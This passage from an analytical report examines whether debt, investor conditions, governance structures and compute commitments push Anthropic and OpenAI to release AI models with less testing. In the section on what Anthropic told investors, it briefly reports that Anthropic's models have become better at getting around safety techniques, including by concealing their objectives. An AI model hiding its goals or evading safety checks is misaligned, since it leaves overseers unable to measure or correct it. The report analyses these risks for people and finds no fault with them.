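Meta's rate was half a percentage point higher than on a similar recent project in Louisiana. The planned Blackstone debt, which 吕 reported in October, would help pay for about 1.5 gigawatts of TPUs. Its yield is at least 1.5 percentage points above the rate on AI XPV's junior notes. Lenders may have become warier of Anthropic or of AI in general, or the new debt may rank lower in the repayment order or have weaker guarantees, either of which could raise the yield without any change in lenders' opinion of Anthropic.

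### What Anthropic and OpenAI owe directly

Anthropic's largest debt on paper is to Amazon, in the form of convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. Amazon invested $8 billion in these notes between 2023 and the end of 2025, and part of that investment has since become preferred stock. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, found that Amazon held every note still outstanding on September 30, 2026, and that Anthropic valued them at $130.5 billion.

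The value of the notes rose because the shares they can convert into became much more valuable. Each rise counts as a loss in Anthropic's accounts, and these losses came to $94.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, though no cash left the company. Mowshowitz regards the notes as effectively converted already. On that reading, the $130.5 billion mostly measures how large a share of the company Amazon stands to own, rather than a loan that Anthropic must earn enough to repay.

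The notes that Broadcom has agreed to take in place of chip rent are closer to ordinary debt. At 9% interest, compounded quarterly, each dollar of rent that Anthropic postpones for five years grows to about $1.56. If Anthropic issued the full $42 billion in notes, the first year's interest would be about $3.8 billion, or 5.6% of its revenue at the third-quarter pace of roughly $68 billion a year. Anthropic didn't expect to issue any of these notes before its share sale, so at the end of September the interest was still only a possible cost.

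Anthropic also pays its suppliers' interest indirectly, through its rent. Once lenders have lent the full $34.5 billion, AI XPV's interest will be about $2.1 billion a year, assuming the A1 notes pay around 5.5%. If the five building projects pay the Lake Mariner rate on average, they add about $1.2 billion a year. Together, these interest payments equal roughly 5% of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter pace. Repaying AI XPV's $34.5 billion in equal parts over five years would take another $6.9 billion a year, which is more than the combined interest.

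Anthropic can afford this interest for now. At a 4% return, the $131 billion that Mowshowitz counted would earn $5.2 billion a year, more than the $3.3 billion of interest included in its rent.

OpenAI's direct debt is harder to establish without a public S-1. The journalist Ed Zitron obtained its audited accounts for 2025, which the *Financial Times* verified. According to Cape Fear Advisors' summary, OpenAI had $13.07 billion of revenue, an operating loss of $20.92 billion and a net loss of $60.4 billion. The roughly $40 billion difference between the two losses looks like another revaluation of convertible and preferred securities rather than interest.

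We don't have a figure for OpenAI's loans, so we can only work out how much it would have to owe for interest to matter. Its revenue was running at nearly $50 billion a year at the end of September, according to 吕. At 8% interest, every $10 billion of debt costs $0.8 billion a year, or 1.6% of that revenue. Interest would reach 10% of revenue only if OpenAI owed more than $60 billion. It may start borrowing more in its own name, since it plans to lead the financing of a data center in Georgia and spend at least $20 billion on it. But even if it borrowed all $20 billion, the interest would be about $1.6 billion a year, which is small next to the $45 billion of cash it expected to burn in 2026.

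### Can a supplier's lender press a developer to release?

Tech Times argued that long-term leases and debt make it harder for AI companies to slow down, because a slowdown could disrupt repayment plans and chip orders. This is plausible for a long, industry-wide pause but less convincing for a developer that wants another six weeks to test one model. AI XPV's lenders receive the same payments during those six weeks as long as Anthropic pays its rent, which it has enough cash to do.

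The lenders to a vehicle like AI XPV also have little to gain from a rushed launch. The A2 lenders earn the same 5.75% even if Anthropic's next model is a hit, but if a badly tested model causes a disaster that bankrupts Anthropic, they have to rely on Broadcom and the used chips for repayment. They would want an early release only if they thought Anthropic would miss its rent payments without one.

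Even then, their contract is with the vehicle. They could still affect the developer in several indirect ways.

Nervous lenders can charge more for new deals, but they can't easily raise the cost of an existing one because the lease sets Anthropic's payments in advance. An extra two percentage points of interest on $35 billion of new debt would cost $700 million a year, or about 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter pace. That seems too little to change a launch date, though it would matter more to a company with less cash.

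A supplier can ask for a prepayment or deposit, which reduces how long the developer's cash will last. In April 2026 Anthropic put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit, and it may have to add more in certain circumstances. Anthropic would have some reason to launch before the end of a weak quarter if such a quarter could trigger a larger deposit, but the reported terms don't establish that it could.

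The lenders' collateral is the racks and buildings, so they can't seize an unreleased model and put it on the market. But if a default led to the sale of the racks it uses, Anthropic would lose computing power it needs to serve customers. That risk gives Anthropic a reason to pay on time, but no particular reason to release a model early unless it needs the revenue to pay.

A **covenant** is a promise in a loan agreement other than the promise to repay, such as keeping a minimum amount of cash or revenue. A covenant tied to a developer's revenue would be strong evidence for the critics' claim. Rijo reported that Broadcom's agreement with Anthropic sets 9% interest on notes issued in normal conditions and 13% on notes issued during a "Breach Period". Each $10 billion of notes issued in such a period would cost Anthropic roughly $400 million more in the first year. But the warning signs Anthropic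 described to investors were failures to pay or to perform its obligations, and a late model is neither by itself.

The closest thing to a revenue covenant comes from Google, which is Anthropic's supplier, shareholder and guarantor. Rijo found that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. If a delayed model made Anthropic miss a target, the delay could cost it far more than a higher interest rate would. Anthropic redacted the targets, so we don't know how hard they are to reach. By contrast, Anthropic can draw on Amazon's credit line as Amazon delivers computing capacity, without having to increase sales.

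Lenders have the most influence when a developer wants more computing capacity, because they can refuse to finance it. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want their platform to finance over 20 gigawatts by 2028 for customers including Anthropic and OpenAI. Broadcom has told its investors that Anthropic's use of the capacity depends on its "continued commercial success." A developer that hopes to be included in the next round of financing has a reason to show growing revenue, and releasing a new model is one way to do that.

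In early 2026 this pressure was probably weak. Epoch AI found that investors arranged much of Anthropic's financing before its revenue surged, largely because Broadcom and Google were willing to share the risk. In August it concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. By October, 吕 reported that investors had begun to scrutinize data-center deals more closely. If that continues, developers may have to show lenders stronger sales before each new deal, and the guarantors will matter even more. Anthropic told its investors that Broadcom's role as both supplier and financier creates potential conflicts of interest that could affect Anthropic's access to computing.

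If a heavily indebted cloud company can't borrow enough to finish a data center, its customer gets the chips late. The delay is more likely to slow the training of the customer's next model than to speed up its release, although the customer might launch a smaller model sooner to fill the gap.

No lender is publicly known to have asked OpenAI or Anthropic to bring a launch forward. That is only weak evidence that none has, since such a request would probably be made in a private meeting, and Anthropic has blacked out large parts of its financing contracts. Evidence of a revenue covenant, or of a lender withholding a loan until a model came out, would make the case that debt pushes developers to release too soon much stronger. It is more important to look for such evidence at OpenAI, because it spends more cash than it takes in, needs outside money to keep paying its suppliers, and has disclosed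 much less about its loans.

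## What investors expect and how they can enforce it

Shareholders may hope for a return, but they have no right to one. Someone who bought Anthropic stock for $83 in its November 2026 share sale has no claim against the company if the price falls to $40, unless Anthropic misled them. An investor who has promised money but not yet paid it has more power, because the contract may let them withhold the money if the company fails to meet a condition.

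Shareholders' hopes can still lead a company to launch sooner. It may have to hit a target to collect money investors have promised, or impress new investors to raise another round of funding. Its employees may want a high price when they sell their shares. Once its shares trade publicly, it also has to report results every three months.

### Funding that depends on targets

Google's agreement with Anthropic has the clearest conditions. In March 2026 Google agreed to buy about $10 billion of non-voting shares and to provide up to $20 billion more, which Anthropic can request until December 2030. Zinner explains that access to the $20 billion depends partly on compute agreements with other companies and partly on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months. Anthropic had drawn none of it by the end of June. It told investors that it has exceeded the revenue targets in the past. If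 it misses one, Google can defer the money tied to that target, so a miss might delay the money rather than cancel it.

A twelve-month total also changes slowly after any one launch. Suppose the target is $60 billion and a new model would add $1 billion a month. Holding the model back for six weeks lowers the total by $1.5 billion, or 2.5% of the target. That could make Anthropic miss the target if it were on track for $61 billion, but not if it were on track for $70 billion. The actual targets are redacted, so we can't tell which case is closer.

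Reports differ on how much of the backers' money is conditional. For Google, Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) gave $30 billion, as Rijo did later. For Amazon, Business Today's *Google to invest $10 billion in Anthropic, may add $30 billion more* (2026) gave up to $20 billion, while Zinner, citing the S-1, gives $15 billion. The gaps of $10 billion for Google and $5 billion for Amazon match what each company paid at the start, so they may come from how those payments were counted. The S-1 figures are safer to use.

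Google's $20 billion has probably shrunk since. Zinner notes that it falls by up to $10 billion if Google uses its option to buy shares alongside the public offering. Google did buy shares in a private sale at that time, but Anthropic hasn't published the size of the purchase.

Amazon releases its $15 billion in $5 billion installments as Anthropic reaches milestones for compute capacity. A late data center could therefore delay the money, and the new capacity also brings new bills. The agreements cap Amazon's ownership at 12% and Google's at 14.99% unless the investor waives the cap. Any funding that would take an investor above its cap stays an interest-free loan instead of becoming shares, so some of what looks like shareholders' money could end up as debt.

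OpenAI accepted a much more intrusive condition in 2025. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion but could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure its for-profit business by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October, and SoftBank paid the rest of its share in December. OpenAI had its own reasons to restructure, so we can't credit the change to SoftBank alone. No similar clause about a model's release date is publicly known, though one would be strong evidence for the critics.

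### OpenAI's unfinished funding round

In September 2026, OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Some investors then cut their commitments during an AI sell-off (Dina, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*, 2026). OpenAI lowered its target to at most $20 billion, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion before the new money. It had secured $11 billion by early December (Ehsan, *OpenAI Is Burning $45 Billion This Year, 80% More Than It Planned*, 2026).

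Some of OpenAI's existing backers questioned its valuation, its way of presenting annualized figures and its nonbinding spending commitments. One financial adviser told the *Financial Times* that no wealthy client had shown interest and that there had been "lots of arm twisting" with existing investors (relayed in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*). *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI has kept the funding round open and moved its expected listing to the first half of 2027.

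This is close to the situation critics describe, in which a company that burns cash has to win over reluctant investors. But OpenAI isn't about to run out of cash. Ehsan estimates that it has more than $100 billion, enough for about two and a half years at the rate the company expects to burn cash in 2027.

The lower valuation also makes little difference to the cost of raising money. If OpenAI raises $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, the new investors get 1.57% of the company, compared with 1.41% at $1.4 trillion. The difference is worth about $2 billion, which is small for a company of this size. Existing shareholders would probably care more about the $150 billion drop in the company's value on paper. The serious danger for OpenAI is that investors refuse to invest at any price it will accept, and a poor model seems more likely to cause that than a delay of a few weeks.

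OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, while it was still looking for investors. The timing is only weak evidence that fundraising prompted the launch, because a round that stays open for months will often overlap with a launch at a company that releases models frequently. Two weeks after the launch, the round was still $9 billion short of its maximum.

Employees are shareholders too, and at a private company they can usually sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale, so they have a reason to want good news beforehand. In October 2025, OpenAI's current and former staff sold $6.6 billion of shares at a valuation of $500 billion. An employee who expects a sale next month might prefer to launch now and test less, while one who expects to hold the shares for ten years has more to lose from a disaster.

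### Anthropic as a listed company

Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that it had received $91.6 billion before fees from its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, and about $26.0 billion from a private sale to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom. Existing holders sold about 2% of the shares in the public offering, worth $2.0 billion, so the IPO mainly funded the company.

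Investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May. Faisal reports that the IPO valued it at $1.5 trillion, well below the $2 trillion first expected. The $83 share price was above the range of $70 to $78 that Anthropic had published the day before it set the price. Whether the IPO was a disappointment depends on which of these figures we compare it with, and none of them obliges Anthropic to do anything.

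The IPO made Google's conditional money less important, and Anthropic can now afford to miss a revenue target. The full $20 billion from Google is 17% of the $117.6 billion that Anthropic has just raised. The IPO money and the $131 billion Anthropic already had add up to roughly $250 billion before fees and recent spending.

A listed company also has to report to the public every quarter, which could make short delays more awkward. Suppose Anthropic postpones a model from mid-November to January, and the model would have earned $1 billion a month. Fourth-quarter revenue would be $1.5 billion lower, a shortfall equal to about 9% of third-quarter revenue. Customers may buy much of that usage later, but investors would still see a weak quarter. If the share price fell, Anthropic would have to give its staff more shares to keep their pay the same. The law professor Stavros Gadinis also sees a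 benefit in listing. He told Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, that a public company faces more questions and has reasons to answer them. Outsiders may therefore notice more easily if testing gets shorter.

Listing seems to have reduced outside investors' formal power. Before the IPO, voting preferred shareholders elected one of the seven directors. According to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, certain share issues triggered investors' protections against dilution unless that director approved them. The listed company's board, as Ortutay describes it, has no seat reserved for those investors. The seven companies in the private sale bought shares without ordinary voting rights, so any influence they have comes mostly from their contracts and from Anthropic's need for chips.

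### Who can choose safety over profit

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, so their directors can weigh interests other than those of shareholders. In an ordinary company, directors who turn down a profitable opportunity for the public's sake may face a claim that they failed their shareholders. Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's offer for Twitter, which was so high that the directors would have had trouble refusing it even if they thought Musk was the wrong owner.

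This status gives directors room to delay a model but doesn't require them to. Delaware law doesn't specify how much weight to give each interest they must balance. Courts will generally accept a decision if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest and reached a conclusion that a person of sound judgment could approve. Members of the public can't sue to enforce the balancing requirement, but shareholders can, and holding $2 million of stock is enough at a listed company.

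Some investors may pay less for shares in such a company, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) pointed out. The protection could therefore make it more expensive for the company to raise money.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has less control over the board than its power to elect most of the directors suggests. It holds that power through a voting share with no economic value. Ortutay explains that the trust directly elects three of the seven directors, and the other shareholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but a board committee that the founders are expected to control must consent to that director's appointment or removal. Gadinis notes that the trustees can't make everyday decisions for the board or management, and might not be able to remove a majority of the directors if they disagreed.

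The trust's independence also depends on who serves on it. Trustee Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Kahn reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (2026). If trustees can expect jobs at Anthropic, their lack of shares protects their independence less than it seems to, though Cuéllar's move doesn't mean that he favored the company while a trustee. Mowshowitz argues that the trust still resembles a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

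Outside shareholders would find it hard to enforce the trust agreement. To sue, they must have held at least 10% of the relevant voting power for a year, and they must keep it throughout the case, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026). At a $1.5 trillion valuation, 10% of the whole company would cost $150 billion. The stake needed to sue would cost less because non-voting shares don't count, but few investors could afford it. The trustees, Anthropic and the founders' company have separate rights to enforce the agreement.

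The founders' 50.1% vote protects Anthropic from shareholders who are impatient for revenue, but it would also protect a rushed launch from shareholders who objected to it. Under Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment and the resulting release plan are adequate. However, Sharma notes that both the board and the trust must approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models already create the risk. This gives the trust a direct say when competitive pressure is likely to be strongest, though Anthropic's managers presumably play a large part in deciding whether their case relies on that argument.

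OpenAI's nonprofit foundation has stronger formal powers over the company. Under the 2025 restructuring, it can appoint and remove the company's directors, and its safety committee can halt a model's release. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. But the same people held most of the seats on both boards, and the foundation received about 26% of the company. At a $1.25 trillion valuation, each percentage point is worth $12.5 billion, which the foundation could spend on charitable work. Its directors therefore have a financial reason to want OpenAI to grow. The voting share held by Anthropic's trustees gives them no such reason.

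### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic told investors that its safety assessments may lead it to delay a model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use. It also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from its technology. Nolan reported that Anthropic's models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that the company's ability to measure their alignment may decline. If so, the same number of testing days would no longer provide the same level of safety.

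These warnings help protect Anthropic legally, because an investor who read that the company might withhold a profitable model will struggle to claim later that it hid the possibility. But saying that it "may delay" does not commit Anthropic to delaying. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, in order to sound like a normal company.

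The political scientist Sarah Kreps told Ortutay that the real test comes when the public benefit is expensive. Anthropic has faced one version of that test. It refused to give the US government blanket permission to use its models for any lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using them. This is decent evidence that Anthropic will give up some revenue on principle. It is weaker evidence that the company would delay a release for more testing, because that would mean holding back a finished model from all its customers while rivals sell theirs.

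Sharma proposes that boards work out the cost of a 90-day delay before they approve a launch, including its effect on cash, computing bills and pay. Anthropic could pay its computing bills during such a delay. Its commitments for the year after September average about $17 billion per 90 days, or 7% of its roughly $250 billion in cash, and its existing models would keep bringing in revenue. The effect on pay is harder to judge from outside because it depends on how closely executives' and engineers' pay tracks the share price.

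## How fast revenue must grow to pay for the compute

A developer can't spend every dollar it earns on compute, because it also has to pay its staff, sales costs, taxes and interest. The revenue it needs is therefore larger than its compute bill:

required revenue = compute payments ÷ share of revenue that can go to compute

A developer that owes $55 million for compute and can spend 55% of its revenue on it needs $100 million in revenue. If lenders or investors cover part of the bill, the revenue needed is the remainder divided by 0.55.

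The share is a guess about the future, but 55% is plausible for a company that roughly covers its costs. Anthropic came close to breaking even in the first nine months of 2026. According to Sacra's investor profile *Anthropic*, the company spent $18.8 billion, or 57% of its revenue, on compute and infrastructure over those months, including compute for research as well as for customers.

### OpenAI's bill through 2030

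After signing new cloud deals, OpenAI raised its projected spending on computing power to around $750 billion through 2030, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by OODA Loop (2026). The projection isn't a total of binding contracts, and the report doesn't give a starting year. As a worked example, suppose OpenAI has to pay all of it from 2027 through 2030.

At a 55% compute share, OpenAI needs $750 billion ÷ 0.55, or about $1.36 trillion of revenue over the four years. Its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of September 2026. If revenue multiplies by the same number, x, every year, then in billions of dollars:

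50 × (x + x² + x³ + x⁴) = 1,364

The solution is about 1.94, so revenue must grow about 94% a year, reaching $97 billion in 2027 and $712 billion in 2030. If outside capital covers half the bill, revenue needs to grow only about 56% a year, reaching $294 billion in 2030.

| Share of revenue for compute | Revenue needed to pay the whole bill | Yearly growth needed | Yearly growth if outside capital pays half |
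|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $1.88 trillion | 114% | 73% |
| 55% | $1.36 trillion | 94% | 56% |
| 70% | $1.07 trillion | 80% | 44% |

The starting revenue affects the required growth rate about as much as the share does. OpenAI expects only $35 billion of revenue for 2026 as a whole, because its revenue was lower earlier in the year. Starting from that figure, revenue would have to grow 116% a year to pay the whole compute bill.

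Outside capital has the largest effect in the table, but raising half of the $750 billion would mean finding $375 billion, or about $94 billion a year for four years. That is slightly more each year than Anthropic's public offering brought in, and OpenAI has struggled to raise $20 billion. Borrowing may not be much easier. Dina reported that OpenAI's debt is expensive because the company has no rating from the major credit agencies. Interest on $375 billion at 8% would be $30 billion a year, about a tenth of the $294 billion of revenue in 2030.

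Whether a company can pay a given total also depends on when the payments fall due. In late 2025 the investor Tunguz estimated a payment schedule for OpenAI's deals at the time, with $50 billion due in 2027, $112 billion in 2028, $173 billion in 2029 and $295 billion in 2030. Tunguz called the model "just a guess," with a margin of error of 30% to 50%, but payments that rise each year are realistic because suppliers can't deliver all the data centers at once. If OpenAI's revenue grows by 94% a year and the $750 billion is spread over the four years in the same proportions, the company has to find about $40 billion from other sources by the end of 2029, which it can repay in 2030. With four equal payments of $187.5 billion, it would be $134 billion short in 2027 alone and $218 billion short by the end of 2028.

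OpenAI doesn't plan for revenue to cover the whole bill. It expects about $105 billion of revenue in 2027, and the July presentation that Stan described forecast $350 billion for 2030. If revenue grows at a constant rate between those years, it totals about $846 billion from 2027 through 2030. If 55% of that goes to compute, it pays for $465 billion of the bill and leaves $285 billion, or 38%, for outsiders to fund. The same presentation projected that OpenAI would spend $278 billion more cash than it took in from 2026 through 2030.

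In November 2025 the bank HSBC forecast a similar gap. OpenAI would need another $207 billion by 2030, it estimated, and would have to get it from debt, new shares or "more aggressive revenue generation," according to Fortune (2025). Critics worry about the push for revenue, but OpenAI's plans rely mostly on debt and new shares, so the most immediate pressure on the company is to keep investors willing to fund it.

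The bill could also turn out smaller. Mark Moerdler, an analyst at Bernstein, put the spending under OpenAI's disclosed agreements at $614 billion through 2030, and even that figure assumes every project goes ahead on schedule (杨, 2026, *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*). If 55% of revenue goes to compute, OpenAI could pay $614 billion with revenue growth of about 83% a year. Moerdler expects annual spending to peak at $184 billion in 2031, which would require $335 billion of revenue that year. OpenAI hopes to pass that level in 2030. On these numbers, its difficult years are 2027 to 2029, when payments are due before revenue has grown enough to cover them.

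### Anthropic's results and its schedule

Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and its revenue grew much faster than its compute costs during that period, but the costs then caught up. Tully reported that the company took in less than $0.70 for each dollar it spent on compute in the last quarter of 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. The first-quarter compute figures below are Sacra's nine-month total minus the later quarters.

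| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Operating result | −$1.7 billion | $1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |

Anthropic's third-quarter operating loss of $567 million came partly from expensive short-term compute. It also included the $2.0 billion of non-cash donation-matching charges that Rijo reported. Without those charges, the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

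The fall in revenue per compute dollar is more worrying than the loss. Between the second and third quarters, Anthropic spent $4.3 billion more on compute and took in $5.4 billion more revenue, so each extra dollar of compute came with only $1.25 of extra revenue. At that rate, 80% of new revenue would go to compute. One quarter is limited evidence, since some of the new compute went into research that may bring in revenue later, and the short-term contracts cost more than the long-term ones that will replace them.

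Anthropic says it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments, but it also expects its growth rate to decline, as Kahn reported. Its payment schedule shows how far growth can slow before it can't make the payments. Nearly all of the payments are for compute, so the same formula applies.

Anthropic has $70.7 billion of compute payments due in the 12 months after September 2026. For those payments to take up 55% of revenue, it would need about $129 billion of revenue, 90% more than a year at its third-quarter pace would bring in. Revenue would have to grow by about 27% a quarter, compared with 47% in the third quarter and 144% in the second. Customers have so far contracted for only $13.8 billion of future revenue, about a fifth of the year's bill, so the rest depends on people continuing to use the models.

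Anthropic needs $821 billion of revenue over four and a quarter years to pay the whole $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030. Starting from the third-quarter pace of $68 billion a year, its revenue has to grow by 43% a year, compared with 94% for OpenAI in the same calculation. If outside capital covered half the bill, 14% a year would be enough. On the 43% path, Anthropic's revenue would be about $285 billion in the year to September 2030. Williams (2026) similarly judges, in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, that annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to pay for the commitments.

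Two items could substantially change the required growth rate of 43% a year. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reported another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated compute payments outside the stated total, presumably a newer estimate for the TPUs due from 2028. If the full $175 billion came due before 2031, the required growth would rise to 58% a year. Canceling the SpaceXAI agreements in early 2027 would save roughly $100 billion and lower the required growth to 32%, assuming the schedule includes their full price. But Anthropic would then have less compute to sell, so canceling would help mainly if demand were weak.

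Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans its purchases around a low-growth case, near the 10th percentile of what it expects, so that it can still pay if demand is lower than expected. If Anthropic has kept to that rule, it can pay for its contracts with less growth than it thought likely when it signed them, which counts against premise 2. But it has signed most of its current commitments since then, and it hasn't published the forecasts behind the rule.

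### What the companies lose and how long their cash will last

*The Wall Street Journal* put OpenAI's third-quarter loss at $10.9 billion, and the *Financial Times* put it at about $13.5 billion. The lower figure leaves out pay in shares, which came to $2.6 billion according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) and accounts for the difference.

The lower figure is also close to OpenAI's expected quarterly cash burn in 2026, which averages $11.3 billion ($45 billion for the year).

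OpenAI's losses are growing more slowly than its revenue. Revenue rose from about $6.7 billion in the second quarter to $10 billion in the third, while the loss before share-based pay fell from $1.50 to $1.09 per dollar of revenue. OpenAI would still have to cut its spending per dollar of revenue by more than half to break even.

Run-rate revenue is harder to determine. According to Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026), OpenAI put its own at about $50 billion in October, $20 billion less than the figure it had given investors a month earlier. Sacra estimates that Anthropic reached $80 billion that month. These figures somewhat exaggerate Anthropic's lead, because Anthropic counts sales made by its cloud partners as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales (金融界, *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元*, 2026).

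OpenAI hasn't published its current cash balance. Ehsan's estimate is more than $100 billion, or about two and a half years of runway. A crude check gives a somewhat lower figure. Your AI Reference (2026) put OpenAI's March 2026 fundraising at $122 billion. If investors have paid all of that and OpenAI had no cash beforehand, it would end 2026 with at least $77 billion, enough for almost two years at the $40 billion it expects to burn in 2027.

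Both estimates are probably too optimistic about OpenAI, because its cash burn may rise again after 2027. If the July forecast of $278 billion still holds, subtracting the $85 billion for 2026 and 2027 leaves $193 billion for 2028 through 2030, or about $64 billion a year. A company that started 2027 with $100 billion would run out of cash around the end of 2028.

The runway also depends on OpenAI tripling its revenue in 2027. If revenue reached $80 billion instead of $105 billion and OpenAI couldn't cut any costs, it would burn $65 billion that year, and $100 billion would last about 18 months. If revenue stayed at $50 billion, the money would last about a year. These are pessimistic cases, because OpenAI would probably cut research, slow its building plans or both.

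Anthropic's operations bring in more cash than they use, so the usual measure of runway, how long until a company's cash runs out, doesn't apply. Its operations generated $6.6 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2026. About $2.7 billion of that came in the third quarter, even though the company reported an operating loss for that quarter. Including the proceeds of its share sales, Anthropic has roughly $250 billion.

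A better test is how long Anthropic could pay its bills if revenue stayed at $68 billion a year. Sacra's figures imply that its cash costs other than compute are about $18 billion a year. In the first 12 months, Anthropic would pay $70.7 billion for compute and fall $21 billion short. Compute would then average $117 billion a year through 2030, and the yearly shortfall would widen to about $67 billion. Its $250 billion would last until roughly the end of 2030, or the end of 2029 if it also had to pay for the extra TPUs in equal parts from 2028. Without the money from the share sales, Anthropic would run out of cash in the spring of 2029.

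This test is harsh because Anthropic would surely cut spending or raise money before 2029, but it is also generous because Anthropic's revenue could fall.

### What a three-month delay would cost

When a model ships late, the developer keeps earning from its older models, so it loses only the extra revenue the new one would have brought in. If its compute contracts are take-or-pay, the delay saves it very little, so we can treat the lost revenue as lost cash.

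Nobody publishes how much revenue a single model adds, so the table gives three assumptions. It uses $100 billion of cash for OpenAI and $250 billion for Anthropic.

| Effect of shipping three months late | OpenAI: revenue lost | Share of cash | Anthropic: revenue lost | Share of cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly revenue is 10% lower | $1.3 billion | 1% | $1.7 billion | 0.7% |
| The company misses one quarter's growth | $3.3 billion | 3% | $5.4 billion | 2% |
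| All growth runs a quarter late for a year | $25 billion | 25% | $28 billion | 11% |

The middle row uses each company's actual third-quarter growth, which probably overstates the model's effect on sales because other things also drove them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributed OpenAI's recovery to price cuts and AI agents as well as to competitive new models.

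The bottom row shows the loss if the delay sets back all revenue growth by a quarter and the company never catches up. Each quarter, the company earns what it would have earned the quarter before, so over a year it loses the difference between the quarterly revenue it would have reached and the quarterly revenue it started with. For OpenAI, which needs to grow from $12.5 billion a quarter to about $38 billion to meet its 2027 forecast, that loss is $25 billion. The figure for Anthropic is based on revenue growing 27% a quarter without the delay, enough to cover the coming year's compute bill.

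A loss that large would require customers to stop increasing their purchases of every product while they waited for one model. But Sacra notes that companies often use both developers' models and move work between them as new releases change which one performs best. A developer that is three months late in answering a rival's launch could therefore lose existing business as well as new sales, though it should also be able to win customers back more easily once it launches. For an ordinary delay, a loss near the middle row seems most likely, with a few billion dollars more at stake if a rival has just released a clearly better model.

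The delay could slow Anthropic's growth, causing it to miss a revenue target or disappoint its shareholders. But the company could still pay every supplier, because even in the worst row of the table it would have more than $220 billion left.

OpenAI could also afford the delay today. In the middle row, it loses about one month of runway at the 2027 rate of spending. In the worst row, it loses between seven and eight months, which would hurt but still leave it close to two years to raise more. But investors might take the missed revenue as a sign that OpenAI can't reach $105 billion and refuse to fund the years after 2027. The same delay would be far more serious late in 2028 if OpenAI had raised nothing by then, because a loss of $3.3 billion could be most of its remaining cash.

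## When fixed payments change the choice of a release date

A developer with a take-or-pay contract owes its supplier the same amount whether it launches a model in March or April. The bill reduces the profit from either launch date equally, so if April was the more profitable choice before the developer signed the contract, it still is afterwards.

This is a serious objection to the critics' claim, because it applies however large the bill is. A simple model shows how it works and where it fails. A developer has finished training an AI model and must decide how many days to test it. With no testing, there is a 10% chance of a serious incident that would cost the developer $20 billion. Testing for t days cuts that chance to 0.10·exp(−t/30), so the chance halves about every 21 days. Each day of delay also costs the developer $20 million of profit. If it owes a fixed bill F, its total expected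 cost in millions of dollars is

F + 20t + 20,000 × 0.10·exp(−t/30)

The first day of testing lowers the expected cost of an incident by about $66 million, which is well worth $20 million. Each further day achieves less. The developer should launch when one more day would save only as much as it costs:

20 = (2,000 ÷ 30)·exp(−t/30), which gives t = 30·ln(2,000 ÷ 600) ≈ 36 days

The launch date doesn't depend on the fixed bill, F. Raising F from $1 billion to $10 billion makes the developer $9 billion poorer but doesn't change the launch date or the 3% chance of an incident.

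The incident figures are invented, but the daily cost is roughly realistic. If OpenAI lost one quarter's growth to a three-month delay, it would lose about $37 million of revenue a day, before subtracting the cost of the compute needed to earn that revenue.

Finance theory has a similar result. In 1958 Modigliani and Miller showed that, without taxes or bankruptcy costs, a company's value doesn't depend on how it finances itself. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*, pointed out that the proof assumes financing has no effect on the cash the business will generate, so it no longer applies if debt changes managers' decisions. Likewise, a fixed bill affects the launch date only if it changes the cost of a day's delay or how much of the $20 billion the developer expects to bear, or if it makes some dates impossible or more expensive.

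| Situation | Best length of testing | Chance of an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Any fixed bill, nothing else changed | 36 days | 3.0% |
| The chips are already paid for and would sit idle | 15 days | 6.0% |
| The owners can lose at most $10 billion | 15 days | 6.0% |
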